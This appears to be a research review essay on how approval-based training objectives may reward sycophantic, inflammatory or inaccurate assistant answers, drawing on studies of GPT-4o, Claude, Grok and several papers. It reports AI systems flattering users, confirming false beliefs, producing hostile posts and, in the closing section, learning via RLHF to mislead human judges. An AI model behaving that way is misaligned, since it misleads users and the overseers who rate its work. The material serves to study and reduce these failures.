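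Many users disliked the change. Some found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend, and Platformer reported a large backlash against the decision to remove GPT-4o at once. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to the company's internal messages. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition, and the Wall Street Journal reported that one of his memos referred to user signals like those behind GPT-4o's success.

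OpenAI's promises are about detecting sycophancy before a release. The company did not promise to stop using thumbs-up ratings, direct comparisons or return visits, and it had commercial reasons to keep them. Calcalist's *"Code red": OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy* has since reported a plan to concentrate on coding tools and business customers. That plan could make daily visits by consumers less important, but it is not evidence that the rewards have changed.

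As of October 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published how much weight user feedback carries in its training, or any comparison of the versions that won and lost its release tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company now rejects a sycophantic version that users prefer.

### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

Anthropic has published more about what its users approve of. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude that could leave people less able to run their own lives. Mrinank Sharma, who led the study, had also led the company's 2023 study of sycophancy. The team looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

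- *Reality distortion*, in which the conversation could give the user false beliefs. For example, Claude confirms a user's theory that her colleagues are spying on her.
- *Value judgment distortion*, in which the user leaves moral judgments to the assistant. For example, he asks whether his girlfriend is a bad person and accepts the verdict.
- *Action distortion*, in which the user hands over personal decisions or actions. For example, she sends her partner a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

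Reality distortion is the closest of these to sycophancy. In its most common form, the assistant validated what the user already believed, and it rarely invented claims outright.

The team used a language model to rate the severity of each kind in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

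The researchers applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 other conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern was consistent across topics, so the difference was not simply due to people giving better ratings to conversations about relationships.

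Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had actually happened. The share of thumbs-up was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the assistant's words or moral judgments in a way that seemed contrary to their own values. These latter users often expressed regret, for example because a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me". This matters when ratings are used as a reward, because users can only mark an answer down for harm they have noticed by the time they rate it.

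The results don't prove that users liked the distortion itself. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, which may also have been warm, long or useful, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more critical reply. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues conclude only that users sometimes prefer such conversations in the short term. But if most users had noticed the distortion and disliked it, these conversations should have received worse ratings than average.

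The researchers then tested whether a reward model would favour the same answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the highest-scoring answer from samples of different sizes. The share of disempowering answers among its picks hardly rose or fell as the samples grew, whereas it would have risen if the model had favoured them.

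This reward model had not learned the preference that the thumbs-up data suggest, but it also did not reliably steer Claude away from disempowering answers. It may have differed from the raw ratings because it was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The test could easily have missed a small effect, because the language model that classified the answers sometimes labeled apparently equivalent answers differently.

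## Would asking users what they value remove the problem?

By asking people what they wanted, the Twitter audit found that what held their attention differed from what they valued. An assistant company could likewise ask users which answers they value and ignore return visits. But this would not fully remove the problem, because many people, when asked, sincerely rate a flattering answer above one that points out their mistakes.

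### Advice that takes the user's side

Myra Cheng, who led the *ELEPHANT* study of social sycophancy, also led the main experiments on this question, which appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared the advice of 11 models with advice from people. A language model judged whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

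endorsement rate = endorsing answers ÷ (endorsing answers + disapproving answers)

Human advisers had an endorsement rate of 39% on 3,027 general requests for advice, and the models averaged 48 percentage points more. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The forum had blamed the writers of all these posts, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. One writer had left rubbish in a park with no bins. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) quotes Cheng's example of a reply that called it "perfectly reasonable" to hang the rubbish on a tree.

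The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, seems to be a difference in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* presents it as a relative increase, in which case a human rate of 39% would imply a model rate of only 58%. But according to The Decoder, individual models were 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate on general advice. For the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero because of how the researchers selected them, so a relative increase could not be calculated.

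When shown 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models also endorsed the act in 47% of the answers that took an explicit position. A typical model took an explicit position on only 1,432 of the statements, so explicit endorsements made up about a tenth of its answers.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such answers affect their readers. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about a quarrel. They read a reply that either endorsed the writer's actions or agreed with the forum that the writer was wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a critical assistant. The sycophantic one endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants do.

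The table gives the effect of sycophantic answers compared with critical ones, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participant's rating | Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | Own conflict, live chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
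| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. In the live chats, people's sense of being in the right rose by about 25%, while their willingness to make amends fell by a more modest 10% or so, leaving the average participant still more willing than unwilling. But participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received critical answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

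Here, unlike on Twitter, what people said they valued did not conflict with what would bring them back. A company that rewarded answers for their perceived quality or the trust they inspired would favour the same sycophantic answers as one that rewarded return visits.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may have come from critical answers persuading people that they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took "neutral" answers as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had actually been at fault. In an earlier version with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say that they deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts. Some of the people who became surer they were right may therefore have been right. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem if one accepts the forum's verdict on who was at fault.

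### Why users don't notice

According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants rated the sycophantic and critical assistants as equally objective. The main text of the *Science* article reports that participants often called sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", but it does not give the comparison with critical assistants. Sycophantic answers affected people more when they thought their adviser was more objective.

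The wording of the answers may help explain this. Models rarely told users outright that they were right. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the model answered that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. That answer reads more like analysis than flattery. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

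General scepticism didn't protect people either. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but the reply affected their judgement just as much.

### Liking an answer and learning from it

An experiment by Hall and Hart, published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, suggests that the wording of the question matters. Lee (2026) describes the design in a Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It Is People Who Choose Agreeable AI"). Each of 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's view, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model without special instructions.

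People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more detail, which Hall and Hart interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. The unmodified chatbot had similar effects to the validating one on enjoyment and effort, so the results may apply to the assistants people already use.

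Asking "Did you like this?" and asking "Did you learn something?" could therefore favour different chatbots. Lee gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how large the disagreement was. People can also feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they may write longer replies to a chatbot that disagrees with them only because they are defending themselves.

### What a rating given at once can measure

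The bread-stall owner's rating of undeserved praise can reflect the harm only if she has noticed it:

average rating = first impression − (share of users who have noticed the harm × points they deduct for it)

Suppose users would give praise for the plan 4.5 stars on first impression and the correction 3.9, but would give the praise 3 stars fewer if they had discovered the false revenue figure. If 2% of them have discovered it when they rate the answer, the praise averages 4.44 stars, still higher than the correction. The praise scores lower only if more than 20% have discovered it. Collecting a million immediate ratings would give the company a more precise estimate of the 4.44 average, but it would not help users find the error.

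When a user asks about a personal conflict, the answer can also change the standard by which she judges it. If the assistant persuades her that she was right, she will naturally think the answer was perceptive. Her rating can be honest, and asking her to reflect carefully may not change it.

### Other ways to ask

A company could change when it asks, what it asks or whom it asks. The next table applies several options to two users, the bread-stall owner and the angry woman who wants to tell the whole family about her sister's debts. The entries are predictions based on the reasoning above, not experimental results.

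| Way of asking | Would the correction of the bread-stall plan win? | Would a challenge to the angry sister win? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Was this helpful?", at once | Only if she checks the sum | Probably not |
| "Was this helpful?", a month later | Probably, if she has opened the stall | Only if she regrets what she did |
| "Was this accurate?" | Only if she checks the sum | Probably not, since she knows only her own side |
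| "Did you learn something?" | Probably | Possibly |
| A stranger judges the answer | Yes, if the stranger checks the sum | More likely, but the stranger hears only one side |
| The people affected judge the answer | Probably, if they depend on her income | Yes, if anyone asks her sister |

**Delayed ratings** have some indirect support, since users in Anthropic's study of Claude gave lower ratings to conversations that seemed to have led them to act against their own values. But later ratings may still miss some harms because users don't connect them with the assistant. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people's dealings with other people feel less satisfying over time. A user might become less satisfied with her friends without rating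 the assistant any lower. Delayed surveys also miss people who have stopped using the product, and the model may have changed by the time the answers arrive.

**Questions about learning** look useful after Hall and Hart's experiment, but the answers depend on how users assess themselves, which flattery can distort. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* covers three experiments in which people discussed political issues with agreeable or disagreeable chatbots. A short test would be more reliable than asking people how much they had learned. For the bread-stall owner, this could simply mean asking what her monthly revenue would be, but most family quarrels have no equivalent test.

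Third parties have less to gain than the user does from hearing that the user is right. This may help explain the small margin in favor of agreement in Community Alignment. But third parties can still be persuaded by a wrong answer, as Anthropic's 2023 experiment with misconceptions showed. They also usually hear only one side of the story.

A test can expose this last problem even if nobody knows who is to blame. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used pairs of posts that described the same quarrel from opposing sides. Before extra training, the four models they tested found neither narrator at fault in an average of 62.9% of the pairs. Each user might have been happy with the verdict, and a stranger who read only one post might have agreed with it.

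### Training on several people's approval

In October 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed giving the people affected by an answer a say in training. Their method, pluralistic preference optimisation, simulates those people with the same language model that it trains. It has four steps:

1. A frozen copy of the model lists people other than the user whom the advice could affect and keeps the three most relevant. When a researcher asked whether he could have an AI write his conference reviews, it chose the authors of the papers, the official overseeing the reviews and the researcher's partner.
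2. The model in training writes ten answers. Some respond to the user in the ordinary way. For others, the researchers tell it to write from an affected person's point of view, or to answer a version of the story retold from someone else's perspective. Without these, nearly all the answers might side with the user.
3. The frozen copy labels each answer as endorsing the user or pushing back. It then predicts whether each of the three people, and the user, would accept or veto that position.
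4. Training makes answers that everyone accepts more likely and answers that anyone vetoes less likely.

The user's own veto is meant to stop the method from simply rewarding criticism. In the first round of training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 84% of the answers that challenged the user drew a veto from at least one simulated person, as did 85% of those that endorsed the user's actions.

The table shows the average results for four small models from different families.

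| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap from the human endorsement rate on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Endorsement rate for harmful acts | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Clears a writer whom Reddit blamed | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both sides of the same quarrel | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The simulated people seem essential. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead let Qwen3-8B choose between its own answers, it endorsed harmful acts 59% of the time after training, up from 52% before. With the simulated vetoes, the rate fell to 3%. Telling the untrained model to consider the people affected lowered the rate to 13%, so a plain instruction achieved much of the improvement, though it helped much less on general advice.

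Training a model to stay neutral was a poor substitute. One user wrote that he didn't really love his girlfriend and had cheated on her the previous weekend. The neutral model told him his feelings were valid and did not comment on the cheating. The model trained with simulated vetoes called the cheating a betrayal of trust and told him to talk to her honestly.

The method does not by itself produce the right amount of agreement. On general advice, Qwen3-8B's endorsement rate was 83% after one round, 70% after two and 45% after three, compared with about 50% for human advisers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the decline reflects over-optimisation, meaning too much training on an imperfect measure. They chose the number of rounds and other settings to match the human rate on a separate set of questions, and a developer without such a target would not know when to stop training.

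As a side effect, some trained models also answered as if they were characters in the user's story, complaining for instance about their own hurt feelings. This happened in 27% of Qwen3-8B's answers about harmful acts, and an extra round of training reduced it to 5%.

The study involved no real people, so we don't know whether the user's actual sister would accept the answers or whether users would tolerate them. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated people may reflect the model's stereotypes. When they ran the method on Llama 3.1 8B without adapting it, the simulated people vetoed every answer, which left nothing to learn from. The results are still good evidence that an objective that includes other people's interests can greatly reduce undeserved endorsement, much as a small penalty reduced hostility in the Twitter audit's stated-preference timeline.

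### The case for warmth

Some people who want comfort are right to want it. A woman who has left a controlling partner might ask whether she was selfish to go. "You did nothing wrong" may be both the kindest answer and the correct one, and an assistant trained to find fault with her could seriously harm her. Even the human advisers in the *Science* study endorsed people 39% of the time, so an assistant that never endorsed anyone would be a worse adviser than they were.

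Warmth also differs from endorsement. In one of their experiments with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues varied tone and endorsement separately, giving some people a friendly, informal reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. Tone did not significantly affect how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. An assistant could therefore acknowledge how much the plan means to the bread-stall owner and still tell her that her revenue would be $7,500. However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite another study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warm and friendly made them more sycophantic, so a developer that rewards warmth also needs to check for undeserved agreement.

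A defender of users' freedom could go further and question whether a company should overrule an adult who knows that the assistant will take her side and wants to vent for ten minutes. People choose sympathetic friends for the same purpose. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that ideal behaviour will vary between individuals, contexts and cultures, and that they did not set out to define it.

This argument is persuasive when the user knows what she is choosing and bears the consequences herself. It is weaker when she believes she is getting an impartial opinion, as many participants apparently did. Telling her that the opinion is not impartial may not be enough, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning labels changed people's view of a sycophantic assistant without reliably reducing its influence. She also cannot consent on behalf of her sister, whose debts the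 whole family might hear about.

Overcorrection also causes problems. After training with simulated vetoes, Qwen3-8B blamed more of the Reddit writers whom the forum had cleared. Users would probably resent this, with good reason. Chatbot Arena voters strongly disliked needless contradiction, so their ratings would give a company accurate information on this point.

Users' ratings are therefore more useful for some decisions than for others. The bread-stall owner is the best judge of whether an answer was kind, clear or too long, so a company has good reason to train on her opinion of those things. But deciding whether the assistant should accept her revenue figure requires checking the arithmetic.

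## Do assistant objectives reward inflammatory answers?

Twitter's ranking put more anger and out-group animosity in people's timelines, but an assistant works under different conditions. A hostile tweet can reach thousands of readers. Some will share it with their own side and others will reply to insult the author, and the algorithm can count both reactions in the tweet's favour. An assistant usually answers one person in private. If a user asks how much rents have risen and the assistant also calls landlords vermin, nobody else sees the remark, and the user may just find it odd.

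In a private conversation, hostility is more likely to come from the assistant agreeing with an angry user. Suppose a tenant writes, "My landlord has kept my deposit. They're all parasites, aren't they?" A useful answer would explain how to dispute the deduction. An answer that also calls landlords parasites might please the tenant more. If so, an objective based on his approval would reward hostility for the same reason that it rewards flattery. Consistent with this, OpenAI reported that the GPT-4o update it withdrew fuelled users' anger as well as flattering them. Chatbot Arena voters also favoured the more agreeable answers to invalid moral claims, though that measure does not separate hostile agreement from gentle agreement.

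Privacy also removes a check on hostility. On X, a landlord who sees a hostile post can report it, and a higher predicted chance of a report lowers the post's score. The landlord doesn't see the tenant's conversation with an assistant, so he can't report it. An assistant could also provoke the user in private, because an objective that rewards long conversations could reward quarrels. When Chai Research trained its chatbots to keep people talking, it counted a message as a success if the user sent another one, whether the user was pleased or angry.

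These arguments are plausible, but there is much less evidence for them than there is on flattery. Researchers have measured flattery in raters' choices, in reward model scores and in models before and after training. The studies closest to hostility deal with populist campaign messages, unsafe answers and political slant.

### Competing for simulated votes

The most direct experiment is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), whose title refers to competitive success gained by sacrificing good behaviour. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real Amazon product descriptions, biographies of congressional candidates and news articles, respectively. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

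For the campaign statements, the training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote two statements for the same candidate.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played 20 voters with different life stories. Each voter commented on both statements and chose one.
3. The model learned to imitate the statement that most voters had chosen. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the voters' comments.

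El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version for the votes of the same simulated audience, using 1,024 new candidates. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the statements for populist rhetoric and disinformation.

| Model and what it learned from | Share of contests won | Populist statements, before and after | Disinformation, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
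| Qwen, votes | 52.4% | 26.7% → 30.0% | 5.7% → 7.0% |
| Qwen, votes and comments | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Llama, votes | 54.2% | 23.0% → 24.5% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Llama, votes and comments | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |

In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions described him as fighting "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The second is inflammatory because it directs hostility at a group. But El and Zou's idea of populism also includes reducing complex issues to slogans and portraying institutions as corrupt, so a statement could count as populist without being angry.

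Of the harms, populism increased the most consistently. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by facts such as age, education and income, populist rhetoric rose by 14% to 25% relative to the untrained models, compared with 6% to 13% for the first audience. Election disinformation did not change on average with the second audience.

Populism cannot explain most of Llama's improvement, though. After training on votes alone, about 1.4 more of every 100 statements were populist. Even if each of those had won a contest that was otherwise a toss-up, Llama's win rate would have risen by only 0.7 points, but it rose by 4.2. The voters must mostly have liked something else about the new statements, perhaps including changes in tone too slight for the grader to flag.

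The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff look clearer than it was by combining results from two models. The 4.9% gain in votes was Llama's, while the 12.5% increase in populist rhetoric and the 22.3% increase in disinformation were Qwen's. Qwen's gain in votes was only 2.4 points in that version of the training.

The other two tasks, social media posts and sales pitches, gave mixed results. In social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% for Qwen, whose posts won up to 57.5% of contests. For Llama it fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%, although Llama's posts also became more popular. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common for both models but stayed below 2%, and with the second audience they became slightly rarer on average. Misleading sales pitches became more common, reaching at most 2.6% with the first audience. El and Zou looked for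 populism only in the campaign statements, so the experiment does not show whether the social media posts became more hostile.

The main weakness is that no real voters took part. GPT-4o mini judged both the training and the contests, so a model could do well by learning to produce what GPT-4o mini picks, which may be only a rough guide to what voters like. El and Zou did test the sales pitches on people, who chose the trained Llama's pitch over the untrained one's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its 55.9% with simulated customers. But a simulation that predicts which sales pitch people prefer may still mispredict whether voters want to hear their opponents attacked.

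El and Zou also compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on random statements. Some of the change could therefore come from the extra training, regardless of what the voters preferred.

Finally, a campaign statement is meant to win over an audience, which makes it closer to a tweet than to an assistant's answer. The result is therefore most relevant when a user asks an assistant to write something for the public. If a candidate's staff approve of drafts that do well with voters, and the assistant is trained on that approval, it could learn to write the attacks that voters like. Some companies already restrict this use. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini itself through OpenAI's service for customers, OpenAI rejected the job because it involved elections.

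### What preference data show

Anthropic's 2023 study of sycophancy looked for 23 features that its team had chosen in advance, so it could not discover a preference that nobody had thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features in the data. It has four steps:

1. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's gives a representation of how the two differ.
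2. A sparse autoencoder, a simple neural network, learns to describe these differences with 32 features. On average, only about four of them apply to any one pair of answers.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to up to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard it if the results do not match the feature.
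4. A regression, much like the one in Anthropic's study, estimates how strongly each feature predicts people's choices, though the relationship need not be causal. It also takes account of the answers' word counts, so that a liking for long answers does not pass as a liking for some feature that long answers tend to have.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The largest effect in Chatbot Arena was for refusals, which were 31 percentage points less likely to win. In the examples where the refusal feature was strongest, the refusal was usually a proper response to an unsafe request, but voters overwhelmingly chose the other answer, which often supplied the unsafe content.

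This preference doesn't by itself show that voters like unsafe content, since someone who asks for a story and gets one story and one apology may choose the story simply because it is the only attempt at what they wanted. But some voters evidently did want the content itself. Movva and colleagues found that answers that avoided sexual or intimate descriptions were 14 points less likely to win, and the effect was unchanged after they removed every pair in which either answer refused.

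Most of the unsafe examples in the paper, however, are sexual or fetish fiction, and none of the 22 features that the researchers could describe in Chatbot Arena is an angry or hostile tone. Voters may still care about hostility, because the method can only find features that vary between answers. If nearly every model answers politely, voters rarely get to choose between a polite answer and a hostile one.

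In two other datasets, tone did vary, and people favoured restraint. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowd-workers' choices, a neutral tone without profanity made an answer 14 percentage points more likely to be chosen. In PRISM, whose participants were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, a neutral, formal tone that avoided inflammatory or partisan language made an answer 9 points more likely to be chosen. PRISM's participants weren't simply choosing bland answers, since they also disliked answers that wouldn't express an opinion on controversial topics.

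These results are the best evidence here against the idea that human feedback generally rewards inflammatory answers. They may not hold in every dataset, since Chatbot Arena voters favoured informal answers and flippant jokes that people in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked. They are also averages over all the conversations in a dataset, so they could hide exceptions. Even if most people who ask about abortion or religion prefer a measured reply, a tenant who has just lost his deposit may prefer one that calls landlords parasites.

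Movva and colleagues also trained a reward model on the Chatbot Arena votes and ran a standard safety test on it. It chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, so far below the 25% expected from guessing that it must have learned to prefer wrong answers. When the researchers reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, its score rose to 46.2%, with no loss on tests of other abilities such as mathematics. A reward model can therefore learn from people's votes to favour unsafe answers, but the score does not separate hostile answers from other unsafe ones.

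Testing whether a reward model favours hostility would require pairs of replies in which neither refuses. For the tenant, one reply might be "Your landlord was wrong to keep the deposit" and the other "Your landlord was wrong to keep the deposit, the parasite." Both take his side, so a higher score for the second would reward hostility, not agreement. A second pair could test provocation by comparing "Your landlord may have had a right to keep the deposit" with and without an insult to the tenant. Repeating both comparisons across hundreds of quarrels would show whether a reward model favours hostility towards the user's opponents, hostility towards the user, or neither.

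### Approval of one-sided political answers

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 7,434 Americans to rate assistants' answers to questions on 20 divisive issues, such as gun control and immigration. The questions came from Reddit posts and ranged from neutral to strongly charged.

For each question, five leading models each gave their usual answer. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for each side of the issue, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph on each side. Participants stated their position, read one answer without knowing where it came from, and rated how much they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

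| GPT-5.4's answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People approved of answers slanted toward their own side, but on average they liked balanced answers almost as much. The gap was larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval of the balanced answer on abortion was 26% lower than their approval of an answer for their own side, and liberals' approval on police funding was 14% lower. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the other side was "wrong".

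The kind of answer an approval objective would reward therefore depends on how much the assistant knows about the user. If users are evenly split and the assistant can't tell which side each one is on, a one-sided answer averages about 0.61 and a balanced one about 0.69, so the objective would favor balance. If the assistant guesses each user's side and argues for it, it scores about 0.75 when it is right and 0.48 when it is wrong. On these figures, slanted answers score higher on average than balanced ones once more than about 78% of the guesses are right. An assistant that remembers its users, or that is asked a question as loaded as the tenant's, might often guess that well.

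However, a slanted answer can still be civil. It can argue for school vouchers, for example, without insulting people who oppose them. The participants' comments suggest that they valued civility, since they praised balanced answers for a respectful, neutral tone more often than they praised the models' usual answers for one. They also strongly disapproved of balanced answers less often (4% of ratings) than one-sided ones (14%). But the participants were judging replies to strangers' questions, one at a time. People who had written the angry questions themselves, and who could compare a civil reply with a hostile one, might have chosen differently.

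### Grok's public posts

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced openly hostile answers on a large scale. Grok has an account on X that replies to other people's posts. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a congressional letter to Musk published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, says that Grok praised Hitler, endorsed violence against Jews and repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour.

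By xAI's account, the cause was three lines in Grok's instructions, not a training reward. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the company says it identified the lines by running experiments. They told Grok to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, xAI said that these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances to engage the user.

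The explanation involves both provoking users and agreeing with them. An instruction to be engaging might encourage outrageous replies in any thread, but an instruction to reflect the tone of a post would make Grok most hostile where people were already being hostile. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* quotes Musk attributing the posts to Grok being "too eager to please". This resembles the tenant's case, except that Grok was replying in public. Users could show any extremist reply they drew from it to the whole of X, so they had a reason to provoke it that they would not have in a private chat.

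The same article reports xAI's claim that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". That is harder to accept in full, partly because xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of text that it could delete. Instructions can only bring out behaviour that a model is capable of, and many models would probably not praise Hitler if told to be engaging. Two days before xAI's statement, Czopek (2025) wrote in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that Grok's training had probably played a role. She also pointed to a different instruction, which xAI had added over the 4 July weekend, not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims.

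If xAI is right, deleting those lines should have been enough to stop the posts. If training with a reward for engagement had made Grok hostile, the hostility would have been in the model itself, and removing it would probably have taken further training.

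## Do assistant objectives reward inaccurate answers?

An assistant might accept the bread-stall owner's figure of $9,500 because she hopes it is right. It might misread a long contract but defend its reading so persuasively that a hurried rater approves. Or it might invent a stranger's birthday because the developer's tests give no credit for "I don't know". These false answers come from incentives to agree, to convince and to guess, respectively, so a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

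### Training for warmth

Reward models sometimes score a response that agrees with a user's error above one that corrects it, and many assistants drop correct answers when a user objects. Training can also make a model less accurate even when it doesn't reward agreement. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) trained five models to sound warmer: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

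The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to be more empathetic and informal without changing their meaning or facts. The five models then learned to imitate the rewritten replies through supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rater or reward model. The table shows how much more often the warm models answered incorrectly than the original models did.

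| Test | Subject | Increase in errors, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and training them to be warmer raised those rates by 7.4 percentage points on average. The article's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe the worst combinations of model and message.

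The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. In one example, a user says he feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

When users stated a mistaken belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users stated no belief or emotion, it was about 7 points higher. Warmth training therefore increased sycophancy, adding roughly 4 points of error that depended on the user's mistake, but most of the extra errors would have occurred even if the user had expressed no opinion.

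Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and arithmetic, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but the warm models' error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. Merely instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect.

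These controls make it unlikely that fine-tuning in general caused the errors. They do not fully separate friendliness from agreement, because Ibrahim and colleagues included validating language in their definition of warmth. The researchers also compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so they may have missed cases where GPT-4o softened a correction. They suggest that a developer might avoid the problem by training on friendly replies that still disagree, but they did not test this.

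### Convincing a rater who cannot check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that training on human approval teaches models to defend wrong answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference optimisation. In one of the experiment's two tasks, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

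The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers about stories and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. They could consult the story or run the program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after training |
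| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories; people's judgments of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories; Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs; the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

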